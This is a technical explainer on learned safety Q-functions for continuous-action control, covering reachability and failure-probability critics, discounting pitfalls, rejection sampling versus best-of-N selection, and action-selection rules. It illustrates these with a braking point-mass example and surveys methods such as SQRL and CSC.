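# Choosing safe continuous actions by searching a learned safety Q-function

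## What a safety Q-function says about an action

A safety Q-function, also called a safety critic, takes a machine's current state and an action it could take, and returns a single number estimating how safe the future will be if the machine takes that action now. The function is now usually a neural network. It mostly serves as a last check before a robot or other controlled system moves. A separate program, built to complete some task, proposes an action, and the controller scores it with the critic. If the score is too bad, the controller must execute a different action.

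Finding another action is easy when the machine has four buttons, because the controller can score all four and press a good one. It is much harder when an action is a list of real numbers, such as the torque for each motor of a robot arm. The controller can't score every possible torque, so it has to search for actions that the critic scores well. Without a usable model of the machine's physics, it has only the critic's scores to judge actions by.

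### States, actions and the Bellman equation

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each time step, the controller reads the state $s$, the numbers that describe the system, such as positions and speeds. It picks an action $a$, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ according to a rule called the dynamics. A policy is any rule for picking actions from states, and the task policy is the one that proposes actions here. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future, which matters a good deal for safety. A photograph of a car near a wall is not a state in this sense, because it leaves out the car's speed.

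In ordinary reinforcement learning each step also yields a reward, and the aim is a large total. Programs usually discount that total, which means that they multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total that follows from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting well afterwards. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

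$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action at the next state. The state value $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$ is the value of the best action available in $s$.

Training uses the same recursion. For each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$, one computes the right-hand side with the current network and adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards this value, called the target. This requires no formula for the dynamics, because the recorded $s'$ is the state the system reached.

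Judging safety requires this look-ahead because an action often causes harm only later. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, give the example of a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the kerb. The car has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision. They call such a state irrecoverable. A useful critic has to give a bad score to actions that lead to irrecoverable states, even when the collision is still far off.

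### A braking example

A point mass slides along a line towards a wall at position 1. It is at position $p = 0.5$ with speed $v = 0.95$. The controller can command any acceleration between −1 and 1 and holds it for a step of 0.1 s. After the step the position and speed are

$$p' = 0.595 + 0.005a, \qquad v' = 0.95 + 0.1a.$$

From there the mass can brake at full strength, which takes a distance of $v'^2/2$, so the gap between its stopping point and the wall is

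$$Q^*(s,a) = 1 - \left(p' + \tfrac{v'^2}{2}\right) = -0.04625 - 0.1a - 0.005a^2.$$

A positive value means the mass can still stop short of the wall, and a negative value means it will hit the wall whatever happens next. Full braking ($a=-1$) scores 0.049, coasting ($a=0$) scores −0.046, and full acceleration scores −0.151. The value crosses zero at about $a=-0.474$, so accelerations at or below that point are safe, and they make up 26.3% of the range.

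Coasting leads to a crash about three quarters of a second later, even with full braking from the next step on. It looks harmless when chosen because it leaves the mass at 0.595, well clear of the wall. The physics here is simple enough to write down the exact value, but for a walking robot, a network has to learn the function from recorded transitions.

### The reachability critic

The worst gap to the wall on the future path, used in the braking example, comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This part of control theory computes the states from which a system can stay out of a failure region forever. It uses a safety margin $g(s)$ that is positive outside the failure region and negative inside it. For the point mass, $g(s) = 1-p$. The value of an action is the smallest margin on the path that follows, if the controller acts as safely as possible from the next step on. A critic that learns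 this value is called a reachability critic, and higher values are safer.

Classical methods solve for this value on a grid over the state space. According to Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, the grid limits these methods in practice to about five continuous state variables. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to learn the value from samples instead and demonstrated this on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

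Their starting point is a Bellman equation with a minimum where the sum used to be:

$$Q(s,a) = \min\{\,g(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\}.$$

The worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst one still to come. The trouble is that this equation does not pin down its own solution. Take any constant below the smallest margin anywhere and put it in for $Q$: both sides agree, although the function now rates every action in every state as a disaster. Fisac and colleagues fixed this with a discount factor, which gives the target

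$$y = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\{\,g(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\}.$$

With the discount, the update is a contraction, which brings any two guesses closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. In Hsu and colleagues' explanation of the new term, the episode ends at this step with probability $1-\gamma$, so that only the present margin counts, and continues with probability $\gamma$. The solution approaches the true worst margin as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, also notes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses the same training target for robot arms that follow safety rules written in plain language.

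Discounting makes actions look safer than they are. The discounted value averages in the comfortable margins of the next few steps, so it can only overestimate the true value. For the point mass, the effect can be calculated by hand, counting margins at the ends of steps. At $\gamma=0.99$, a perfectly trained critic with its threshold at zero accepts accelerations up to about −0.26, which is 37% of the range, although only 26.3% of the range is safe. At $\gamma=0.95$, a perfectly trained critic gives coasting a score of +0.053 and accepts it, and the mass hits the wall. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *FAITH*, a safety method they tested on a 29-joint humanoid. Their critic's target is the discounted solution, which can differ from the true value, so they treat a passing score as a practical estimate and not as a certificate. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman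 Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) similarly criticizes some recent discounted formulations for obtaining the contraction by altering what the value originally meant.

*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that any exact solution of the undiscounted equation is a valid safety check, provided it accepts at least one action somewhere. The true value is the most permissive of these solutions, so the others may reject safe actions but won't accept unsafe ones. The paper adds a term to the training loss that pushes the network towards more permissive solutions. Most reinforcement learning algorithms with neural networks have no convergence guarantee on such an undiscounted problem, though the discounted and undiscounted versions both trained stably in the paper's vehicle simulations.

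### The failure-probability critic

A margin function is easy to write for a wall and hard to write for "the robot drops the cube". Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, ask for less: an indicator $I(s)$ that is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 if it is not. Their critic, part of a method they call SQRL, estimates the discounted probability that a failure comes later. Its target is

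$$y = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where a policy supplies the next action $a'$. In a failure state the value is 1. One step before a certain failure it is $\gamma$, two steps before it is $\gamma^2$, and so on. This is a failure-probability critic, and for it lower is safer.

Because the score is discounted, a future crash raises it less the further away the crash is. Srinivasan and colleagues list a default discount factor of 0.7 and reject actions that score above 0.1. An action certain to lead to a crash in six steps scores $0.7^6 = 0.118$ and is rejected, but one certain to lead to a crash in seven steps scores 0.082 and passes. A score of 0.08 therefore can't be read as an 8% chance of failing. With these settings, a crash more than six steps away can't by itself cause a rejection, even if it is certain. This is not an objection to their results, since they chose both numbers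 by cross-validation for their own tasks and recommend tuning them before a robot attempts the real task.

### Whose behaviour comes after the first action

Both critics score a single action, but the future also depends on every later action, and the two targets differ in how those later actions are chosen.

The reachability target takes the maximum over $a'$, so its value is based on the best possible behaviour from the next step on. With continuous actions, finding that maximum requires a search during training. This search is usually replaced by a safety actor, a second network trained to output the action that the critic rates safest. Tabbara and colleagues therefore describe their critic's value as the outcome of taking the candidate action once and then following the safety actor. Zhang and colleagues train their critic in the same way.

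The failure-probability target uses the next action of a particular policy, so an action's estimated risk depends on that policy. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that if the training data come from a mixture of policies that includes a random early one, even a cautious action looks dangerous, because reckless actions follow it in the data. They therefore define the critic for a policy whose later actions must also pass the critic's safety check. In their implementation, however, they draw the target's next action from the unconstrained policy, because early in training the critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions.

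For the point mass, changing only the later policy can change which actions pass. The state and physics are the same in both of the following cases, as are the discount of 0.7 and the threshold of 0.1. If the later policy keeps whatever speed it has, even full braking now leads to the wall in six steps and scores 0.118, so the critic rejects every action. If the later policy instead brakes as hard as it can, coasting now leads to the wall in eight steps, scores 0.058, and passes.

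A passing score from a critic that assumes perfect later behaviour means only that a way out exists, and the controller still has to take it. He and colleagues build this into their definition of a valid check: any action that passes must lead to a state in which some action passes again. By induction, the system then stays safe forever, as long as the controller finds a passing action at every step. Such an action can be hard to find. If the point mass brakes at −0.5, which is safe, then only accelerations below about −0.97 are safe at the next step, 1.5% of the range. If it brakes at −1, 29.4% of the range is safe at the next step.

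### Why the function needs the action as an input

A state value would be easier to learn because it has fewer inputs, and it can indicate whether the current state is still recoverable. But to choose between two actions, the controller would have to compare the values of the next states, and it needs the dynamics to predict those states. He and colleagues make this point about control barrier functions, the most common safety certificates in control engineering, which depend only on the state. The condition on an action $u$ in state $x$ involves $B(f(x,u))$, the certificate evaluated at the next state, so the controller needs the dynamics $f$, or an estimate of them, while it is running. This is true even of methods that learn the certificate purely from data.

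Suppose two carts in the braking example are identical except that the motor of one is wired backwards, so that a command of +1 brakes. Both carts can do exactly the same things, so they have the same state value, which is $1-(p+v^2/2)$ wherever they move towards the wall. But the safe commands are those at or below −0.474 for the normal cart and those at or above +0.474 for the reversed one. The controller cannot work out which cart it is driving from the state value, however precise that value is. It can do so from a Q-function learned from each cart's own transitions, because the training targets include the effect of each command.

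Training builds the dynamics into the Q-function's scores, so scoring a candidate action at run time takes one evaluation of the network. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends this to systems with disturbances. Once the two value functions are available, checking an action requires neither explicit dynamics nor an assumption about the form of the uncertainty. He et al. also argue that if one identifies a model and then learns a certificate, the errors of the two compound. With a state-action critic there is only one learned object, but nothing else is left to catch its mistakes.

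### Threshold, accepted set and the search

An action passes if its score is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$ for a failure-probability critic, or at least $\varepsilon$ for a reachability critic.

| | Failure-probability critic | Reachability critic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | discounted probability of a later failure | worst safety margin on the future path |
| Safer is | lower | higher |
| Action passes if | $Q(s,a) \le \varepsilon$ | $Q(s,a) \ge \varepsilon$ |
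| Needs from the data | a yes/no failure label | a signed margin for every state |
| Later actions come from | a given policy | the best available, in practice a safety actor |

Papers differ in their sign conventions. Zhang et al. and He et al. both measure violation instead of margin, so lower is safer in their worst-case critics too, and comparing their formulas with the table requires flipping the sign.

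For an exact, undiscounted reachability critic the right threshold is zero, but in practice people treat the theoretical value as a starting point for tuning and raise it. Tabbara and colleagues use a small positive $\varepsilon$ to allow for learning errors. Sue and colleagues train a different kind of critic, using an ordinary sum of rewards designed so that zero separates recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. For their simulated car, they chose a threshold of 67.38 after a parameter sweep.

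All actions that pass in a state form the accepted set,

$$\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(s) = \{\, a \in \mathcal{A} : Q(s,a) \ge \varepsilon \,\},$$

written here for a reachability critic. It is a different thing from the set of actions that are really safe. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that verify each action against a model of the system, and there the verified set always lies inside the truly safe one: the check may turn down a safe action, but it never lets an unsafe one through. They are also clear that without such a model these methods do not apply. The accepted set of a learned critic comes with no such promise, and it can stick out beyond the safe set wherever the network is wrong.

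The controller's problem is then to find a member of $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon(s)$, and normally a convenient one. A common formulation asks for the smallest change to the proposed action $a_{\text{prop}}$:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \ \|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,a) \ge \varepsilon.$$

For the point mass with an exact critic and $\varepsilon = 0$, the minimisation is easy. The accepted set is the interval from −1 to −0.474, so if the task policy proposes coasting, the solution is −0.474. With a neural critic, the constraint is a network of thousands of weights, and the accepted set can have any shape, including separate pieces or holes. The controller can only find accepted actions by evaluating the critic at one action after another. Searching a grid of actions is practical only in very low dimensions. On a humanoid with 29 joints, such as the one Zhang and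 colleagues use, ten settings per joint already make $10^{29}$ combinations. The accepted set may also be empty, in which case the minimisation has no solution and the controller needs another rule, such as taking the action with the best score even though it violates the constraint.

There are several ways to search for a safe action. The simplest draws candidates at random, usually from the task policy, and discards those that fail the threshold. If more than one passes, common rules are to choose the candidate nearest to the proposed action or the one the critic rates safest. Gradient methods start from one action and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that improves the critic's score. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of candidates, keeps the best-scoring ones, and draws the next batch around them. Another option is to do the computation during training, by training a safety actor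 or a correction network that outputs a replacement action in a single pass.

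## Drawing actions and rejecting those that fail the threshold

The simplest search uses the task policy itself as the source of alternatives. This requires a stochastic policy, which outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. The distribution is usually a Gaussian whose mean and spread come from a neural network that reads the state. With a failure-probability critic, the controller does the following at each control step:

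1. Draw a candidate $a$ from the policy $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$.
2. Score it with the critic.
3. If $Q(s,a)\le\varepsilon$, execute it. If not, go back to step 1.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The executed action follows the policy's own distribution, with the failing actions cut away and the rest scaled up so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{1}[Q(s,a)\le\varepsilon]}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s)=\int \pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{1}[Q(s,a)\le\varepsilon]\,da.$$

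The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $Z(s)$ is the probability that a single action drawn from the policy lies in the accepted set. In the braking example, a policy that draws accelerations uniformly between −1 and 1 has $Z=0.263$, and the filtered policy draws uniformly between −1 and −0.474.

Truncation keeps the relative probabilities of the actions that pass, so if the policy was twice as likely to pick one as another, it still is. In the model-based methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey, one common replacement rule instead draws uniformly from the verified safe set, regardless of the policy's probabilities.

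The sampler never needs to compute $Z(s)$, but the learning algorithm might. Many algorithms update a policy using the log-probability of the executed action, which for a filtered policy is $\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log Z(s)$, and $Z$ changes with the policy's parameters. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) notes that when the safe set is complicated, one can estimate this term only by sampling, and its gradient is even harder to estimate. Earlier work mostly ignored the term and used the log-probability of the unfiltered policy. According to Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, this severely degrades performance, and better approximations significantly improved it on their three benchmarks. They assume the constraint set is given for every state. With a critic,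 one has to test actions one at a time to find which are accepted, which makes the correction harder to compute.

### SQRL: two phases, two ways of drawing

Srinivasan and colleagues draw actions differently in the two phases of SQRL. Pre-training uses an easier version of the task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. In this phase, they use rejection sampling to find actions that score just below the threshold, because clearly safe actions alone would teach the critic little about where the boundary lies. This gives the critic data where its mistakes matter most.

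Fine-tuning on the harder task uses a more standard filter. At each step, the controller samples $k$ actions from the policy and masks out those the critic rates unsafe. It then picks one of the remaining actions at random, with weights that depend on the policy's probability for each. If none remain, it executes the sampled action with the lowest predicted risk.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe weighting the surviving actions in proportion to their log-probability, which can't be literally right because log-probabilities can be negative. Presumably they weight by the probability itself. But the survivors are already draws from the policy, so likely actions appear more often among them, and weighting by probability counts the policy's probabilities twice. With many draws, the executed action has a density proportional to $\pi(a\mid s)^2$ on the accepted set. If the policy is Gaussian,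 squaring its density keeps the mean and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt2$, so the robot explores about 30% less widely than it would under the policy alone, even in states where every action passes. Picking uniformly among the survivors would give the truncated policy exactly. The effect is weaker when the number of draws $k$ is small, and Srinivasan and colleagues do not state the $k$ they used.

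Fine-tuning also adds a term to the policy's training objective that penalises actions based on the critic's score. The algorithm adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The penalty pushes the unfiltered policy towards actions that pass the threshold, so later draws fail less often.

SQRL was tested in three simulated settings. In the first, a point moves across a plane to a goal, with noise added to its actions. The direct route is a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and there is a longer, safe way round. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a 1% fall rate. The second is Minitaur, a four-legged robot that pre-trained at 0.3 m/s and then had to run at 0.4 m/s. With SQRL, it fell around 5% of the time during learning. With the same learning algorithm but no critic, it fell about three times as often.

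In the third setting, a five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a cube, and the new task requires a larger rotation than the hand practised. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but the unconstrained algorithm did better at the rotation. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to an overly cautious safety policy. When no candidate passed, the fallback action typically stabilised the robot and limited the reward it could collect for the rest of the episode.

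Over several trials, the point consistently took the long way round the lava with the threshold at $\varepsilon=0.05$ and went straight between the pits at 0.2. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the drawing rule, though. The baseline without a critic also lacks the penalty in the objective, so the drop in falls can only be attributed to the method as a whole.

### The SQRL theorem and its assumptions

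Srinivasan and colleagues prove by contradiction that every policy arising during SQRL's fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below $\varepsilon$. If the filtered policy's risk reached $\varepsilon$, it would at some point have to take an action with a substantial probability of leading to a failure state. But an exact critic would have scored that action above $\varepsilon$, so the filter would have removed it.

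The argument needs four assumptions, which they make for the analysis "but *not* in our experiments":

- After pre-training, the critic gives the true discounted failure probability for every state and action the robot experiences.
- Any action that can lead into a failure state does so with a probability above $\varepsilon$. Smaller risks do not exist.
- The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that come up in fine-tuning.
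- Every state that is not itself a failure offers some action that can lead to another such state.

The theorem's assumption of an exact critic does not hold in practice, because a neural network only approximates the failure probability. SQRL's training targets also follow the unfiltered policy, while the theorem concerns the filtered one.

Ruling out small risks is also unrealistic on a noisy system. In the lava task, the chance of falling presumably shrinks gradually as the point moves away from the pit, so some actions will carry a 5% risk. These can pass a threshold of 0.1, and the point can take many of them in a row.

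The coverage assumption conflicts with the method's purpose, which is to carry safety over to a task the robot has not practised. Minitaur at 0.4 m/s visits states that it rarely reached at 0.3 m/s. A related problem appears in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), where the critic's training data come from a safety policy and rarely include the task-oriented actions the filter must later evaluate, such as dragging a bag along a table. This is less of a problem for SQRL because its pre-training data come from a policy that attempts a similar task.

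The assumption that a safe action always exists fails for anything with momentum. A speeding car one metre from the kerb has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

The theorem is about a policy that never takes a failing action, but the controller sometimes takes one because all $k$ draws fail. The assumptions don't mention this gap.

### Conservative Safety Critics: the best of 100 draws

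Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a failure-probability critic and a policy together, with no separate pre-training. The critic's training loss makes it overestimate risk on purpose. Their method, CSC, states the basic redraw loop as its rule for executing actions, with a threshold that moves:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_C).$$

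Here $\chi$ is the tolerated failure rate and $\hat V_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. An episode ends at its first failure, so $\hat V_C$ is also a failure rate. The bracket is the unused part of the tolerated rate, and the factor $1-\gamma$ spreads it over an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The threshold tightens as failures in the previous round increase and loosens as they decrease.

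With their discount factor of 0.99 and $\chi=0.03$, a policy that never failed in the last round gets a threshold of only 0.0003. If a crash were certain at the end of a 500-step episode, an exact critic would give it a score of $0.99^{500}\approx0.0066$, over twenty times that threshold. In the first round the algorithm sets $\hat V_C=\chi$, so the threshold is zero. Once the failure rate exceeds $\chi$, the threshold turns negative, and no action can pass if the critic outputs probabilities. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn manipulation tasks, instead calibrates its thresholds once, on 50 successful and 50 failed validation runs, then fixes them at risk values of 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65 for its three tasks.

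A learned critic that overestimates risk will often score every action above the 0.0003 threshold, and an uncapped loop would then never stop. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note this and limit the loop to 100 iterations. In their main description, the controller draws 100 actions, keeps those that pass, and executes the one with the lowest predicted risk. If none pass, it executes the lowest-risk draw anyway.

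In both cases the controller executes the lowest-risk draw of the 100. If any draw passes the threshold, the lowest-risk one does too, so the threshold doesn't affect which action the controller executes. The rule is therefore best-of-100 selection, not rejection sampling. The appendix instead describes the cap as a limit on redraws, which would mean executing the first draw that passes. That would be rejection sampling with a cutoff, which behaves quite differently. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers on language models also use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-$n$ selection.

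The difference matters most for exploration. Take the braking example with uniform draws, and suppose the critic's score falls steadily as braking gets harder. Rejection sampling executes accelerations spread evenly between −1 and −0.474, with an average of −0.737. Best-of-100 executes an average of −0.98, with about an eighth of the spread. Far from the wall, where every acceleration passes, rejection sampling executes the first draw and so leaves the policy's distribution unchanged, while best-of-100 still brakes nearly as hard as it can. The policy can counteract this only by narrowing its own distribution, since the selection can't pick an action that the policy never samples. The training data also contain few moderate actions, so the critic gets little evidence about whether they are safe.

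The policy update introduces another mismatch. It treats each recorded action as a draw from the previous policy, although the action is the safest of 100 such draws. This is a stronger form of the log-probability problem that Stolz and colleagues describe.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, with four random seeds each. In two, a point or a car had to navigate while avoiding traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, without toppling it in one task and without moving it out of bounds in the other. In the fifth, a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom learned to walk. They compared CSC with an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a reward penalty of 10 per failure, constrained policy optimisation, and a safety critic built from an ensemble of 20 networks. They report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe exploration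 methods, with task performance comparable to or better than all of them. The ensemble and constrained policy optimisation also came close to zero failures eventually, but much later than CSC.

Lower values of $\chi$ gave fewer failures and slower learning. Because $\chi$ also constrains the policy update, this doesn't show that the execution threshold works. Failures continued even at $\chi=0$, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attributed to the critic's errors early in training, and their average dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Some failures are unavoidable in this setting because the critic can only learn to recognize failures from examples. Supplying 1,000 labelled transitions in advance lowered the failures in the car task considerably. As with SQRL, no comparison changes the drawing rule alone, so the experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from best-of-100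 and how much from the pessimistic critic.

### How often every draw fails

Write $p$ for $Z(s)$, the chance that one draw passes. The draws are independent given the state, so each fails with probability $1-p$ and all $N$ fail with probability

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}.$$

Drawing $N\ge \ln(1/\delta)/p$ candidate actions keeps the chance of an empty search below $\delta$, where $p$ is the probability that a single draw passes the threshold. The required number of draws grows only logarithmically in $1/\delta$, but in inverse proportion to $p$. Over a run of $T$ steps, the chance of at least one empty search is at most $T(1-p)^N$. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) uses the same bound for a capped rejection sampler inside a larger proof.

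In the braking example $p=0.263$ for uniform draws, so 16 draws find a safe acceleration more than 99% of the time. If $p$ stayed the same for 100 steps, or ten seconds, about half of all runs would still include at least one step where none of the 16 draws was safe. With 31 draws per step, fewer than 1% of runs would include such a step.

The action the controller picks also affects $p$ at the next step. Braking at −0.5 leaves only 1.5% of the range safe, and 16 draws then all fail 79% of the time. A filter that accepts any action just inside the threshold can therefore steer the system into states where drawing usually finds no safe action, even though some exist.

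Suppose the action has seven coordinates, such as one for each joint of an arm, and is safe only if each coordinate falls in its own interval covering 26.3% of the range. Then $p=0.263^7\approx8.7\times10^{-5}$, and 200 draws include at least one safe action about 1.7% of the time.

| Uniform draws | $p$ | Chance that 200 draws all fail | Draws for a 99% chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking example | 0.263 | negligible | 16 |
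| Same, one step after braking at −0.5 | 0.015 | 5% | about 310 |
| Seven coordinates at 0.263 each | 0.000087 | 98.3% | about 53,000 |

*Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) gives the textbook example of rejection sampling, in which the accepted region is the middle third of a unit cube in every direction and so fills $3^{-n}$ of the volume in $n$ dimensions. Rejection sampling is inefficient in high dimensions even when the accepted intervals are wide. For a hand with 24 joints, if 90% of each joint's range were acceptable, a uniform draw would pass only 8% of the time.

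This result depends on the assumption that the coordinates are independent. If only one of the seven joints matters for safety in a given state, $p$ is 0.263 whatever the other six do. In general, $p$ depends on how many coordinates the constraint restricts at once. The constraint may restrict almost none of an arm's joints in open space, and all seven when the arm reaches into a narrow box.

When the action is a single number, the controller can score a grid of actions instead of drawing them at random. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for insulin dosing in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Every three minutes, its controller predicts the near-term risk of each dose in a fixed list and keeps the doses with a predicted risk of at most 0.25. Among those, it picks the one with the highest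 estimated task value, whereas CSC picks the one with the lowest risk. If no dose passes, the controller gives the one with the lowest predicted risk.

The simulated adults spent 82.0% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 77.3% under PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, but they spent more time with dangerously low glucose (4.2% compared with 2.2%). The results varied a lot between the ten patients. Each step took about 4.4 ms, compared with 62 ms for a planner that tracks the patient's hidden state.

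During the last 48 hours of evaluation, the predicted risk was above 0.25 at 47.6% of the steps. Liu and colleagues compare these predictions with the glucose response that followed, so the predictions appear to be for the doses given. If so, at nearly half the steps no dose on the list passed, and the lowest-risk rule chose the dose.

### Drawing from a competent policy

SQRL and CSC draw from a trained policy rather than uniformly, so $p$ is the probability that the policy proposes an accepted action. If a policy in the braking example has learned to slow down and proposes accelerations with mean −0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, 74% of its draws pass. With seven such coordinates, 12% pass, and 38 draws give a 99% chance that at least one passes, compared with 53,000 for uniform draws. This is probably why a method that draws actions can work on a 24-joint hand.

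A policy that doesn't account for the wall can pass the threshold less often than uniform draws do. If it proposes coasting, with mean 0 and the same standard deviation, only 0.9% of its draws pass, about a thirtieth of the rate for uniform draws, and 100 draws all fail 41% of the time. Training tends to make this worse, because a policy's distribution usually narrows as it learns the task. With a narrow distribution, $p$ is close to 1 if the mean is safe and close to 0 if it is unsafe.

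For this reason, the average pass rate is a misleading guide to how many draws a controller needs. If a policy's draws pass 99% of the time in 95 out of 100 states and 1% of the time in the other five, 94% of its draws pass overall. But the controller only has to search after a draw has failed, and 84% of first failures happen in the five states where draws rarely pass. After a first failure, the next draw in the same state passes just 17% of the time.

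The penalty in SQRL's fine-tuning objective addresses this by changing the policy itself, but only gradually, over many updates. Another option is to change where the candidates come from. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) studies a policy that improves on a known safe one while staying within a set ratio of it. Drawing from the improved policy is efficient when the limit rarely binds, because nearly every draw passes. When the limit binds often, drawing from the safe policy can be more efficient. Candidates can also come from a mixture of the two. A controller with a safety actor could similarly take some of its candidates from around that actor's output.

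*Safe Score Matching* (2026) draws one action from the policy, adds Gaussian noise to it to make $K-1$ more candidates, and uses the safest of the $K$ to estimate whether a safe action still exists in a state. With a fixed critic, any error in this estimate is on the cautious side, since the best of $K$ candidates is never safer than the best of all actions. That guarantee does not extend to the critic's training, which uses the same estimate in its targets. If the noise is small, the candidates also stay close to the policy's sample, so when that sample is to coast towards the wall, nearly all of the candidates coast too.

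After $M$ failed draws, Stolz and colleagues switch to hit-and-run, a random walk that repeatedly picks a direction and jumps to a random point along it that is still inside the constraint set. The computation grows at worst with the cube of the number of dimensions, however small $Z$ is, provided the set is well-conditioned (not too long and thin). This is difficult to apply to a learned critic because the accepted set may be in separate pieces, and because the walk has to start from an action inside the set, which the failed draws did not find.

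## Taking the nearest safe action or the safest one

After scoring its candidates, the controller needs a rule for picking one, and SQRL, CSC and the insulin controller each use a different rule. Even with the same critic and candidates, the choice of rule can affect how close to danger the machine runs and how much of its task it completes.

### Three rules for one critic

The nearest-safe rule is the minimisation given earlier, which looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that meets the threshold. The safest-action rule uses only the critic, here a reachability critic:

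$$a_{\text{safest}} = \arg\max_{a}\ Q(s,a).$$

The highest-task-value rule needs a second Q-function, $Q_{\text{task}}$, which a separate training process learns from the task reward:

$$a_{\text{task}} = \arg\max_{a}\ Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,a)\ge\varepsilon.$$

The nearest-safe rule returns the proposed action unchanged if it passes the safety check. The safest-action rule, applied at every step, would override every proposal, and the robot would never do its task. Controllers therefore normally use it only when a proposal fails the check, an arrangement control engineers call a least-restrictive filter, or a switch.

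In the braking example, with an exact critic and a threshold of zero, the nearest-safe rule replaces a proposal to coast with braking at −0.474, as before, while the safest-action rule selects −1. If the task rewards speed, $Q_{\text{task}}$ rises with acceleration, so the highest-task-value rule also selects −0.474. The nearest-safe and highest-task-value rules agree whenever there is only one control, the accepted set is a single interval, and the task value falls steadily on both sides of the proposed action.

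With more than one control, the nearest safe action can differ from the safe action with the highest task value. Suppose the cart has two motors whose commands average to the acceleration, and the task value is $-(4a_1^2+a_2^2)$, so a command to the first motor lowers the task value four times as much as the same command to the second. The proposal is zero for both. The nearest-safe rule sets both motors to −0.474, for a task value of −1.12. The highest-task-value rule sets them to −0.19 and −0.76, which slows the cart equally, for a task value of −0.72. Distance from the proposal approximates lost task value well only if the task is about equally sensitive to every control. A filter can correct for this by weighting each direction by how quickly the task value falls along it.

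The highest-task-value rule also brings in the errors of a second network. Liu and colleagues handle these with an ensemble of task critics. They take the highest estimate in the ensemble, $Q^+$, and the lowest, $Q^-$, and mix them according to the predicted risk $\hat\rho$ of the dose:

$$Q^{\text{gate}} = (1-\hat\rho)\,Q^+ + \hat\rho\,Q^-.$$

A riskier dose gets a more pessimistic value. But a dose passes only if its risk is at most 0.25, so the optimistic estimate has at least 75% of the weight for every passing dose. That favours doses on which the critics disagree, which may well have little data behind them. The training reward also includes a penalty for predicted risk, which works against this preference.

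Many task policies, such as hand-written controllers and policies that imitate demonstrations, have no $Q_{\text{task}}$. The nearest-safe rule is the natural choice for these policies because it needs only the proposed action.

### Small errors at the threshold

The nearest-safe rule usually picks the first action that passes, which is on the edge of the accepted set. In the braking example, after the mass brakes at −0.474, full braking is the only safe action from the next step until it stops, about nine steps in all.

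If the critic overestimates every value by 0.01, about a fifth of the value of full braking, the nearest-safe rule now brakes at −0.369, and the mass hits the wall at a speed of 0.14 even if it brakes fully from then on. The same error doesn't affect the safest-action rule, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change which action has the highest one.

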